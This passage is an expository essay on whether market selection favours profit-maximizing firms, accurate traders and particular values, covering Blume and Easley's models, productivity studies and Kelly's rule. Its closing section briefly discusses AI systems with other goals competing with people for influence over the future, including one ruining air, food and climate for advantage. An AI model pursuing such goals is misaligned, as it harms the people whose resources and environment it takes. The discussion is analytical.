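Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for the conditions under which selection would produce profit maximizers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, reexamined those conditions in light of later evolutionary theory. Routines like those Nelson and Winter later described would fill the gap.

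Alchian's substitute for heredity was imitation. Firms look for what successful firms have in common, such as a conventional markup or advertising policy, and copy it. Some copy badly and stumble on something better, which adds to the variety that selection acts on. Firms can also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best method. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. In a changing market, a firm cannot even be sure that a change was an improvement, because it cannot compare this year's result with what a different choice would have earned.

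Winter (1971) gave adaptation by firms an important role. Blume and Easley doubt that adding it to their own model would make the hypothesis that only profit-maximizing firms survive hold. A way of learning that finds the best choice in steady conditions may fail when many firms are learning and changing those conditions as they do.

### Whether the more profitable firm displaces the less profitable

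Profitable firms can displace others only if they compete for the same customers or resources, and competition is often weak. Blume and Easley describe two firms, each the only producer of a good that people badly want. Neither can disappear, however poorly it is run, because the price of its product would rise sharply as its output fell. Large organizations can also survive as weak competitors because institutional advantages keep their failure rates low, according to work by Barnett discussed in *Evolutionary Logics*.

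*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarizes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which selection may end up favoring less skilled firms. In the model, a firm's results depend on skill and luck, and the luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good results increasingly come from luck.

Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) stresses that the most profitable firms tend to drive out others, but it also observes that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions. A bakery that delivers by van may earn more than a corner shop when fuel is cheap and less when it is expensive. If fuel prices keep swinging, neither kind of business has to displace the other. Selection can itself change the ranking if a rule's profit depends on how many firms follow it, as when rye bread is profitable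 only while few bakeries make it.

### Beating a rival by earning less

Even when competition is fierce and firms' behavior persists, the winning firm may not be the one that maximizes its own profit. Suppose a city has two bakeries, A and B. The price of a crate of bread, in dollars, is 100 minus the total number of crates they bake, and each crate costs $10 to make.

| Crates from A | Crates from B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
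|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both bake 30 crates, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If A raises its output to 45, the price drops and A's profit falls from $900 to $675. B's profit falls further, to $450, because B has no extra sales to make up for the lower price. If the bakeries grow in proportion to their profits, A gains market share.

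Both bakeries earn the same margin on each crate, so A's lead over B is

lead = (price − 10) × (A's crates − B's crates)

When B bakes 30 crates, A's lead over B is largest if A bakes 45. If B then copies A, both profits fall to zero. Neither bakery can get ahead by changing its output from there. If A goes back to 30 crates, its profit rises to $450, but B's rises to $675. If A expands to 50, the price drops to $5, and A loses $250 while B loses $225. Selection on relative profit therefore keeps both bakeries at an output where neither makes a profit.

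Economists associate this argument with Mark Schaffer (1989) and Fernando Vega-Redondo (1997), but it follows from Alchian's remark that a firm's position relative to its actual competitors is what counts. It also resembles the market with dirty firms in the previous section, where a type of firm spread even though it lowered everyone's growth. Here, customers gain part of what the bakeries lose, because bread now costs $10 a crate.

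How far the example applies depends on the number of firms and on which firms selection compares. If 99 bakeries each maximized their own profit in this market, the price would already be $10.90, so there would be little profit left for a spiteful bakery to destroy. And if the bakeries compete for capital with profitable firms in other industries, beating a rival bakery will not save one that earns nothing.

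### A market in which firms grow only from their own earnings

Blume and Easley asked whether selection would favor profit maximizers in a complete model of an economy, where prices respond to what firms do. In their first model, a firm buys inputs in one period and sells the output in the next. Each firm has one owner, who divides its revenue between personal spending and reinvestment. Firms cannot borrow or take outside investment, so retained earnings are their only source of capital. Some firms get the most revenue they can from the money they have, which in this model is the same as maximizing profit, while others follow different rules.

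Their main theorem compares two owners, h and k. Let Rₕ and Rₖ be what each firm gets back from the last dollar it invests, and let βₕ and βₖ measure the owners' patience, as the weight each puts on the next period relative to the present one. For every period, calculate the ratio

βₖRₖ / βₕRₕ

and multiply the ratios together. If the product shrinks toward zero as time goes on, so does firm k's share of all retained earnings.

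The reason is easiest to see when each owner reinvests a constant fraction β of revenue, as in the worked examples. If both firms have constant returns to scale, each dollar a firm invests brings in the same revenue R however much it invests, so its capital is multiplied by βR every period. The product of the ratios then tracks k's capital relative to h's. If the owners are equally patient, so that β is the same for both, and h gets back $1.10 per dollar while k gets back $1.05, k's capital relative to h's falls to about 10% of its starting level after 50 periods and about 1% after 100.

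A profit maximizer will therefore displace a rival that has the same technology and an equally patient owner, provided the rival repeatedly does noticeably worse and its returns don't increase with the amount it invests. This supports the hypothesis, but patience also matters, because an owner who spends too much of the revenue can lose to a more frugal owner of a worse firm.

### Why the survivors may still run the economy badly

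The theorem is about which firms survive, not whether capital ends up in the right places. Blume and Easley show the difference with an economy that has one input and two goods, bread and butter. From each unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and firm 2 makes 0.001 of bread and 1 of butter. Both maximize profit, and neither is redundant.

How the market behaves depends on how readily people will replace one good with the other. A parameter r measures this, and a more negative r means people insist more strongly on having the two together. Capital settles into the textbook equilibrium proportions when r is above about −1.49, but not when it is below.

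When r = −3, the textbook equilibrium gives firm 1 about 53% of the capital. If firm 1 starts with 50%, bread is slightly scarce and its price is high. Firm 1 makes a large profit, reinvests it and reaches 61% in the next period. There is now too much bread, and because people want butter with it, the price of bread collapses. Firm 1 makes a loss, and its share drops to 39%. The model's equations give 84% and 36% for the next two periods. Each correction overshoots, so the share keeps swinging around the equilibrium without settling there.

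Profit works here like a thermostat that reacts too strongly. When r is just below −1.49, the economy alternates between two states, and as r falls further, it cycles among four. When r is negative enough, the path becomes chaotic, with firm 1's share ranging from about 0.2 to almost 1. Although every firm maximizes profit, the economy never reaches a Pareto optimal allocation, in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off.

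Tjalling Koopmans anticipated the problem in 1957. He wrote that if the penalty for failing to maximize is the basis for believing that firms maximize, then "we should postulate that basis itself". Following his advice changes the prediction for the bread and butter economy. An economist who assumes maximizing firms and a standard equilibrium predicts constant relative prices, while one who models how the same firms grow and shrink predicts that relative prices will swing.

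With more firms, selection can even remove the efficient ones. Blume and Easley's next economy has four:

| Firm | Bread per unit of input | Butter per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful, because the right combination of firms 1 and 2 could always produce more. For example, giving firm 1 about 26% of the input and firm 2 the rest yields as much bread as firm 4 and 0.76 units of butter instead of 0.70. In the textbook equilibrium, only firms 1 and 2 operate. But when r falls below about −1.78, firm 4 survives alongside them, and below about −7.64, only firms 3 and 4 survive.

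The wasteful firms win because they cope better with the swings. In an extreme case, bread is almost worthless in one period and butter in the next. Firm 3 earns 1.5 times as much per unit of input as firm 1 when only butter has value, and 0.9 times as much when only bread does. Over both periods, firm 3's capital grows by a factor 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times that of firm 1. Firm 4's advantage over firm 2 is even greater.

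This does not contradict the theorem, which compares only two firms at a time. No single efficient firm consistently beats firm 4, although firms 1 and 2 together could if someone divided the capital between them correctly. If firms 1 and 2 merged, a single owner would make that decision, and firms 3 and 4 would disappear. The simulations do not depend on firms 3 and 4 being profit maximizers, and these firms could follow some other rule while the two maximizers drive each other's prices up and down.

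A better method may therefore fail to enter the market. Blume and Easley start with only firms 3 and 4, choose an r at which the economy swings among four states, and let an entrepreneur discover firm 1's technology. In their simulations the entrepreneur loses everything, even with a third of all the capital at the start.

### What happens when investors can choose

An obvious remedy is to let people invest in any firm. An investor who foresaw a bread shortage next year could fund firm 1 now, and the swings would die out. Friedman's version of the argument already allowed that outside money could keep a failing business going.

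Blume and Easley add a market for loans and a market for investment in firms. If all investors foresee prices and returns correctly, and each technology has at least one profit-maximizing firm, the economy reaches the textbook equilibrium. But selection doesn't cause this result, because investors never fund the inferior firms that competition would otherwise remove.

Inferior firms can operate only if some investors are wrong about them. Selection then acts on investors, and an inferior firm lasts as long as the investors who believe in it have money. To test whether those investors would lose their money, Blume and Easley return to the economy with two firms, set r at −3, and add a third firm that produces 80% as much as firm 2 from the same input. One investor always expects the textbook equilibrium prices. The other always puts 87.5% of their investment into firm 1 and the rest into the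 third firm.

The investor with the sensible forecast takes over only if they start with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. With any less, they put slightly too little into firm 1, so its product becomes scarce and its returns rise. The misguided investor has a large stake in firm 1 and gains more from the shortage than the inferior firm loses. In the long run, the sensible investor's share of wealth varies between about 38% and 71%, and the inferior firm keeps getting money.

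The result depends on how the sensible investor splits money between the two good firms, and any split is equally good to someone who expects the same return from both. Blume and Easley chose a rule that produces this outcome, and they note that similar rules can instead lead to the textbook equilibrium from any starting point. So the example proves that bad firms can survive indefinitely, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

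If investors were equally patient and had the preferences used in these examples, one who forecast correctly no matter what everyone else did would drive out anyone who funded only badly run firms. Blume and Easley consider this level of foresight too demanding. For example, if a misguided investor moved all their money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, the perfect forecaster would have to know this in advance and make an exactly offsetting move each time.

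## How strongly selection acts on real firms

Economists use census records and company accounts to find out how often badly run firms survive outside Blume and Easley's models. Most of them study productivity, the output a firm gets from its inputs, and ask whether productive firms take business away from unproductive ones. A common measure is value added per employee, which is a firm's revenue minus the cost of everything it uses except labor, divided by its number of employees.

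### Splitting up an industry's productivity growth

An industry becomes more productive when its firms improve, but also when business moves from worse firms to better ones, or when good firms open and bad ones close. Economists separate these causes with a decomposition. For firms that operate in both of two years, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) write it this way in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*:

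ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢΔπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢπ̄ᵢ

Here Π is the industry's productivity, πᵢ is the productivity of firm i, and sᵢ is firm i's share of the industry's workers. A bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is the within-firm component, which measures the effect of changes in firms' own productivity. The second is the between-firm component, which measures the effect of shifts in their shares. The formula is closely related to the Price equation, with the between-firm component in place of the covariance.

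Suppose two bakeries each employ half of a city's bakers. One makes 100 loaves per worker per day and the other 60, so the average is 80. A year later they make 104 and 64, and the better bakery employs 55% of the bakers. The average is now 86. Improvement inside the bakeries accounts for 4 of the 6 extra loaves, and the movement of workers accounts for the other 2.

Fuller decompositions add terms for entry and exit. Average productivity rises when a bakery more productive than the rest of the industry opens, or when a less productive one closes.

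Economists usually read the between-firm component as the strength of selection, but it measures only where workers went, not why. A productive bakery, for example, may have grown because someone built a housing estate next door. A negative component means that workers moved, on balance, toward less productive firms, though the choice of formula can change the sign.

Dosi and colleagues applied the decomposition to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts between firms contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. Nearly all the rest came from change within firms. The United Kingdom and the United States, which have a reputation for freer markets, did not stand out, and no industry stood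 out consistently across countries. In textiles, shifts between firms contributed 57% of productivity growth in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries.

Dosi and colleagues did not measure the entry and exit of firms, an important part of selection, because they could not tell a firm that had closed from one whose records were missing. Their American sample also included only firms listed on a stock exchange. About half of new firms close within five years in the countries with data. It is unclear how much this turnover adds to productivity, since researchers have found small effects in the United States and Israel and larger ones in Canada.

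Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini review more of this evidence in *Replicator dynamics in value chains* (2019). Among German manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, researchers found a weak tendency for productive firms to gain market share, which was stronger after reunification exposed firms to new competition. A follow-up study could not confirm this tendency. In China, where productivity grew rapidly, shifts in market share between firms again explained little of the growth.

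### How well productivity predicts growth

A more direct test is whether productive firms grow faster. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues ran this test on Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French manufacturers from 1989 to 2004 in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010). They compared firms only within narrow industries, such as footwear or machine tools. For each industry, they calculated how much of the variation in one measure, such as sales growth, goes along with variation in another.

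| Link between | Italy, yearly | France, yearly | Italy, 4–5 year averages | France, 5-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and profitability | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Productivity and growth | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Profitability and growth | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The figures are averages across industries, and a value of 1 would mean a perfect link. More productive firms clearly earned higher margins, but neither productivity nor margins predicted well which firms grew. The link between productivity and growth weakened when the data were averaged over several years, although averaging should have made a slow effect easier to see.

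The yearly link is weak, but how weak depends on how one reads the index. Bottazzi and colleagues read it as a share of the variation that their whole statistical model explains, which puts productivity's contribution to growth below 5% in most industries. Their formula, however, divides by the total variation in growth, and on that reading the contribution is 12% or 13%. The higher figure fits better with the later study of four countries, which used a similar index and a method that also counts lasting differences in productivity between firms. In that study, productivity accounted for 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median French industry, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in the United Kingdom.

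In the four-country study, Dosi and colleagues also estimated how a firm's productivity this year and last year affects its growth. This year's productivity had an effect of about +0.2 and last year's about −0.2. If a bakery becomes 10% more productive and stays that way, then in the first year its sales grow about 2 percentage points faster than they otherwise would. In the second year the two effects cancel out and growth returns to normal, so the bakery gets a one-time gain in sales. The usual theory of selection, replicator dynamics, instead predicts that a lasting advantage brings extra growth every year until the better firm has the whole market.

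Even the one-time gain may overstate the effect of efficiency on growth. If a television program sends crowds to a bakery, the bakery's sales and value added per employee both jump before the owner has time to hire, even though nobody has learned to bake more efficiently. Dosi and colleagues checked whether past growth predicts later productivity, but that test would not detect a link within the same year. They accept that their estimates are, if anything, probably too high.

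Selection could still be strong in the long run even though the share of explained variation is small, because the growth of individual firms is so erratic. In the four-country data, growth rates typically differed from their industry's average by about 20 percentage points in France and 40 in the United Kingdom. Suppose half the firms in an industry have a method that adds 2 points to their growth every year, and luck moves each firm's growth by 20 points either way. The method explains only about 0.25% of the variation in growth. Yet if the two halves started with equal total sales, after 50 years the half with the method would sell about 2.7 times as much as the other, because luck averages out across many firms and the advantage does not. Bottazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their records are too short to show what happens over decades.

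Slow selection would also explain why firms in the same industry differ so much in productivity. In the average British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the mean is more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. If competition removed inefficient firms quickly, the gaps would not be that wide unless new inefficient firms were appearing just as fast.

### Efficiency and the power to charge more

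All of these results measure output in money. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker and sells them at $2 each, while another makes 80 and sells them at $3. The second makes fewer loaves per worker but looks more productive in the accounts, because it brings in $240 per worker against $200. It may be able to charge more because its bread is better, or because it is the only bakery within walking distance.

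Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated the effects of efficiency and demand in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* by studying industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities. Producers with higher physical productivity, such as more loaves per worker, tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher productivity measured in revenue tended to charge higher prices. Efficiency and strong demand each affect whether a producer survives, and studies based on revenue had understated both effects by mixing them.

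This is a reason to think that physical efficiency matters more than the European studies suggest, since they corrected for industry-wide price changes but not for differences between firms' prices. It also means that selection can favor more than efficiency. A firm pays its wages and rent out of revenue, so it can survive by producing cheaply or by charging more. Market power, the ability to keep prices well above costs without losing many customers, therefore helps a firm survive just as a better oven does.

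Profit is a poor predictor of which firms last. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed newly founded American firms in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* and found that relatively productive ones were more likely to survive, while relative profitability had no significant effect. Neither explained much of the variation in survival. A young firm can lose money for years if its investors expect it to grow, and a profitable one can close because its owner retires.

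If capital and workers moved freely to wherever they earned the most, gaps in revenue productivity within an industry would tend to close. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that if China and India had narrowed these gaps to the US level, the same capital and labor would have produced 30–50% more manufacturing output in China and 40–60% more in India. Errors in the data can look like misallocation, and using the United States as the benchmark instead of a perfect economy removes only part of that problem. But even if the true gains were half as large, a great deal of capital and labor was staying where it produced less.

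Selection can also weaken over time in a single country. Jobs have moved between American businesses more slowly in recent decades. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that businesses were adjusting employment less in response to changes in their productivity, and that this accounted for a significant part of the slowdown. The changes in productivity had become larger, so smaller changes could not explain the slowdown.

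### Why efficient firms may not grow

One explanation is that many firms in the same industry do not really compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues give the example of the Fiat 500, the Audi A4 and the Ferrari, which statisticians put in one industry although few buyers choose among them. Ferrari's higher value added per worker takes no customers from Fiat, but if Fiat becomes more efficient, it can gain on other makers of small cars. This would account for the finding that improvements in productivity predict growth while differences in productivity levels do not. A study of compact cars in Germany, which Cantner and colleagues describe, gives the idea some support. It measured each car's quality relative to its price and found rather compelling evidence of selection.

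Customers may also stay with an inferior firm because they don't know about a better one or don't want the trouble of switching. Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that imperfections like these let firms of very different efficiency coexist without much pressure. The pressure seems weakest on big firms. Dosi and colleagues compared firms with fewer than 250 employees to larger ones in 20 British industries and 11 American ones. In 18 of the British industries and 10 of the American, shifts between firms made up a larger share of the smaller firms' contribution to productivity growth than of the larger firms'.

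Growth also takes money and a willingness to spend it. The owner of an excellent bakery may be unable to get a loan, or may prefer a comfortable income to a second shop. Selection would then favor only firms that combine high profits with a habit of reinvesting them, as Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) note in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*.

Firms compete for employees and capital as well as customers, and the traits that help in one market may hurt in another. Holm and colleagues point out that a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff, which raises its costs and reduces the advantage that made it grow. Managers can also lose track of an organization that expands quickly. Economists call the resulting loss of efficiency the Penrose effect, after Edith Penrose.

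A firm's growth can depend on its business partners too. Cantner and colleagues built a model of supply chains in which each firm has one supplier and one customer, and only the last firm in each chain competes for consumers. Suppose two mills supply two bakeries:

| Chain | Mill's cost per loaf | Bakery's cost per loaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mill, poor bakery | $0.50 | $1.30 | $1.80 |
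| Poor mill, good bakery | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.60 |

Shoppers choose the cheaper bread, so the second chain expands, and its mill expands too because every additional loaf needs flour. If each chain started with half the market, the average cost of milling rises from $0.55 to $0.60 as the worse mill takes over. Selection favors the better bakery but also the worse mill. If the good mill had supplied the good bakery, the gap between the chains would have been $0.40 instead of $0.20, and the better firms would have won faster.

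In the simulations of Cantner and colleagues, firms also found ways to cut their costs, so a market's average cost could keep falling even while higher-cost firms gained share. Decomposing productivity growth in that market would give a large within-firm component and a negative between-firm component, which resembles the results from some real industries. The model doesn't prove that supply chains cause those results, and it assumes that the mills cannot compete for each other's customers. When the simulated firms could switch partners, selection among suppliers returned.

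### If routines could be copied like software

All the firms in these studies depended on people to carry out their routines, so we can only infer how the same constraints on selection would affect firms run largely by AI agents.

The limits on staffing would probably loosen the most. A bakery that wants to double its output has to hire people and teach them its methods, and some of those methods will be lost. A firm whose work is done by software can start another thousand copies of an agent that already knows the routine. It would not have to bid up wages, although it might bid up the price of computing power. A good method could then spread as fast as its owner can pay for machines to run it, so access to money might matter more than it does now.

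Loyalty between trading partners could weaken as well. If AI agents did the purchasing, they could compare hundreds of suppliers every day at little cost, and a good mill would no longer be stuck with a poor bakery. Customers' habits might weaken for the same reason. But a seller can deliberately make switching difficult, for instance by storing a customer's records in a form that no rival can read.

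There is no such reason to expect market power to fade. Only those with the right to copy an agent can do so cheaply, and a firm that keeps its best agents secret could expand quickly while its rivals couldn't imitate it. Selection would then be faster, but it would still reward high prices as well as low costs. Cheap copying also wouldn't make very different products, such as a Ferrari and a Fiat, compete with each other.

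Faster selection might also be hard to see in the statistics. Bottazzi and colleagues think that much of the selection among technologies and product lines already happens inside firms, when managers drop an old process and expand a better one. An operator that tests a thousand versions of an agent and keeps the best ten does the same on a larger scale. The gain would appear in the within-firm component, even if no company lost business to another.

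## Which beliefs, saving habits and values accumulate wealth

In the last of Blume and Easley's models, a badly run firm lasted as long as the investors who believed in it had money. Which firms survive therefore depends partly on which investors keep their money. Investors can increase their share of wealth by saving more than others or betting better, and economists have worked out how much extra saving makes up for worse bets, and vice versa.

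### Kelly's rule

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bookmaker offers even odds on every toss. A gambler has to decide how much of their wealth to bet on heads each time.

| Share of wealth bet | Average wealth after one toss | Typical growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04 times the start | +2.0% |
| 50% | 1.10 times the start | −3.3% |
| 100% | 1.20 times the start | total loss at the first tails |

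Betting half gives a higher average than betting a fifth, but that average comes from a few gamblers with extraordinary luck. After 100 tosses, gamblers who bet half have on average almost 14,000 times what they started with, yet one who sees the expected 60 heads has only 3% of their starting wealth left. Kelly's rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the bet that maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, or equivalently its expected logarithm. Here that means betting a fifth.

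The gap between average and typical results affects whether "noise traders", who trade on worthless information, can survive. De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that noise traders could last as a group because they take more risk and so earn higher expected returns. Most would do badly, but a lucky few would get rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply with a simple model in which this works only if there are infinitely many traders. In any finite group, no trader stays lucky enough to make up for the rest, and the group's share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

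In a financial market, the odds depend on what everyone bets. Suppose some tickets pay $1 if the next coin toss is heads and others pay $1 if it is tails. A trader following Kelly's rule divides their money between the tickets in proportion to the true chances of heads and tails, whatever the tickets cost. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, traders who follow this rule eventually hold all the wealth. But if nobody follows it, as Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, the richest traders need not be the best forecasters, because a timid trader with the right beliefs can lose to a bolder one with wrong beliefs. Sandroni shows that accurate forecasters do win if traders choose how much to save and are equally patient.

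### How patience can make up for a false belief

Two traders with equal starting wealth bet on a fair coin. Trader A correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and trader B believes it is 0.6. If they invest equal amounts and each splits the money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, a heads ticket costs 55 cents, the average of the two beliefs. After heads, A's investment is multiplied by 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 0.91, and B's by 0.6 ÷ 0.55, or 1.09. After tails, the factors are 1.11 for A and 0.89 for B. One head and one tail multiply B's wealth relative to A's by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so B slowly falls behind A.

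*Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) shows that wealth shares also follow replicator dynamics when traders are equally patient and have logarithmic preferences. Each trader's share is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's average probability for that outcome. Blume and Easley point out that this formula is Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, with wealth shares in place of degrees of confidence. The market as a whole therefore "learns", but in this example it cannot become more accurate than its best-informed trader.

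Patience again enters as the weight β that a person puts on the next period, which economists call the discount factor. In this example, a trader with a β of 0.95 spends 5% of their wealth each period and invests the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that discount factors and beliefs alone decide who survives in a complete market, one where people can bet on every possible outcome. Their proof requires total income to stay within fixed limits. For independent events such as coin tosses, the two factors combine into a survival index:

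survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs and is zero if those beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

| Trader | Discount factor | Belief in heads | ln β | Error | Survival index |
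|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |

B eventually holds almost all the wealth despite its false belief, and the price of a heads ticket on a fair coin settles at 60 cents. B would have accumulated almost all the wealth with any discount factor above about 0.970.

This market maximizes the average of its traders' indexes, weighted by wealth. Each trader's index stays the same whatever the others do, so this average keeps rising, apart from luck. Prices don't have to become more accurate as the average rises, because a trader's higher saving can make up for less accurate beliefs.

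Ties make prices even less reliable. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes the chance of heads is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.6. They are equally wrong, so they have the same index. According to *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), both survive, but each repeatedly comes close to owning everything, so the price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents.

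### How long the process takes

B's advantage over A is about 1.1% per toss. If heads and tails come up equally often, B needs 206 tosses to go from half the wealth to 90% of it. But each toss moves their relative wealth up or down by about 20%, so luck can outweigh this advantage for a long time. After 206 tosses, A still has a 22% chance of being richer. That chance takes about 1,500 tosses to fall to 2%, which at one toss a year is longer than any stock exchange has existed.

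Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. If their preferences are identical, those with false beliefs cannot survive indefinitely, but with realistic numbers their elimination is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate.

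### Where the survival index fails

The index needs another term if total income keeps growing. Let g be the growth rate of income and γ a person's relative risk aversion, which also measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time. For a common family of preferences, Blume and Easley's 2008 calculation adds (1 − γ)g to the index. If income grows by 2% a period and γ is 1 for A and 2 for B, B's index falls to about −0.061 and A wins instead. B saves less because B expects to be richer later and wants to enjoy some of that income now.

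In an incomplete market, traders with correct beliefs may be unable to bet against those who are wrong. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while another, equally patient, believes that it triples. With the preferences in the example, the first saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the second saves three-eighths. If they start with equal wealth, after ten periods the trader with the correct belief has less than 2% of the total. If the two could trade a security that let them bet on the return, the optimist's share would fall toward zero instead.

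Optimism can also help a trader accumulate wealth in a complete market. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, studied traders who spend nothing until a final date, so saving habits play no part. A rational trader with a risk aversion above 1 invests more cautiously than Kelly's rule recommends. An optimist about the stock market takes more risk, which can bring their portfolio closer to Kelly's. In one example, risk aversion is 5 and dividends grow at an average rate of 12% with a volatility of 18%. The paper's formula implies that the optimist eventually holds nearly all the wealth if they overestimate growth by less than about 26 percentage points. If risk aversion is 1, the rational trader already follows Kelly's rule, and a trader who makes any mistake about growth ends up with almost none of the wealth in the long run.

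The optimist's success depends on traders being barred from spending earlier. In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues let traders with identical preferences spend throughout. The better forecaster then wins if either total income or relative risk aversion has an upper limit.

Traders who lose their money can still influence prices. The 2004 paper opens with an example in which a trader with negligible wealth buys claims that pay out mostly when the economy does terribly. Other people want income most then, so even small purchases change the prices of such claims a great deal. In this example, the purchases halve the stock's price.

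Real traders also revise their beliefs, and many of them are now algorithms. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways of learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible models of the world and gives more weight to those that predict well. A no-regret learner assumes no model and adjusts its bets so that its average growth approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Its regret is its cumulative shortfall from that strategy. An algorithm survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

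A Bayesian learner whose candidate models include the true one has bounded expected regret, and it drives out no-regret learners, whose regret keeps growing, if slowly. But if all of its models are slightly wrong, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and the no-regret learner drives it out. Tiny random errors in updating have the same effect. So competition does not always favor the same way of learning, and the winner can depend on an error so small that it goes unnoticed for a long time.

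### Whether competition also selects among values

The survival index doesn't depend on what a trader ultimately wants to buy. Someone saving for a cathedral doesn't drive out someone saving for a yacht if they are equally patient and equally well informed. Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether competition outside the model would also be neutral between final values, the things someone wants for their own sake.

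The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the pessimistic side in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People spend time and money on art, play, humor and friendship. Bostrom feared that agents that gave these up would crowd out those that didn't, because they could put everything into work and making more agents like themselves. In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialized programs. Eventually the economy is still growing, but no one is conscious to enjoy it. He proposed a single world authority as a remedy.

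The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists who use up local resources to launch their next ships sooner will reach new places first. Lineages that put everything into speed will therefore occupy the frontier, even if their founders set out for some other reason.

In both arguments, spending on what one values counts as a handicap. Suppose two funds each earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of its wealth every year on what its owners care about and the other spends nothing. After 100 years, the fund that spends has 37% as much as the other, and after 500 years it has 0.7%.

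Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, replied to this line of thought in a 2012 essay, arguing that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than just spreading. Colonists who want a universe full of happy lives can expand as fast as anyone else and create those lives once the expansion is over. In the example, the first fund could spend nothing for 500 years and then have as much to spend as the second.

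The AI researcher Paul Christiano later called the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever strategy an AI system with other goals might use to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much influence, and decide later how to use it. If people began with 99% of all resources, they would keep about 99%.

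Blume and Easley's results support this reply up to a point, since they show that selection acts on patience and beliefs rather than on what people want to buy. But selecting for patience means selecting against values that have a deadline. Someone who wants to relieve the suffering of people alive today, or who wants a happy childhood for their own children, cannot wait 500 years.

### Values that are costly during growth

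Some values cost money throughout the period of growth. An owner might insist that workers, human or digital, live well while they work, since later spending can't make up for it if they don't. If this costs 1% of the owner's wealth a year, then after 50 years of competition the owner has 61% as much as a rival who doesn't bear the cost, and after 500 years only 0.7%. At 0.01% a year, the owner would still have 95% as much after 500 years. Such values are therefore least likely to survive a long competition in which living well is expensive, and this is the case where Bostrom's fears are most convincing.

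Other values rule out some strategies altogether. A person who objects to fraud or threats cannot use them for 50 years without giving up that value. People also need air, food and a tolerable climate, so they cannot copy an AI system that gains an advantage by ruining all three. Christiano offered strategy-stealing as an assumption to examine and listed ways it could fail. For example, people may not know how to build AI that pursues their interests as capably as other AI systems pursue their own.

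Waiting also requires values to stay the same. Over 500 years, a fund would pass through about 20 generations of trustees. If each generation diverted a tenth of the remaining money to its own purposes, only 12% would be left for the founder's. In the Price equation, this loss belongs to the within-type term, and it can be large even if the fund never loses money to a competitor. A fund that aims only to grow is easier to keep to its purpose, because anyone can check its balance.

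It is also hard to decide when "later" has come. Once patient savers start spending, anyone who keeps saving gains on them. In Shulman's case, the race ends when no unclaimed territory remains. An economy that keeps growing may never reach such a point, so the advice to wait could apply forever.

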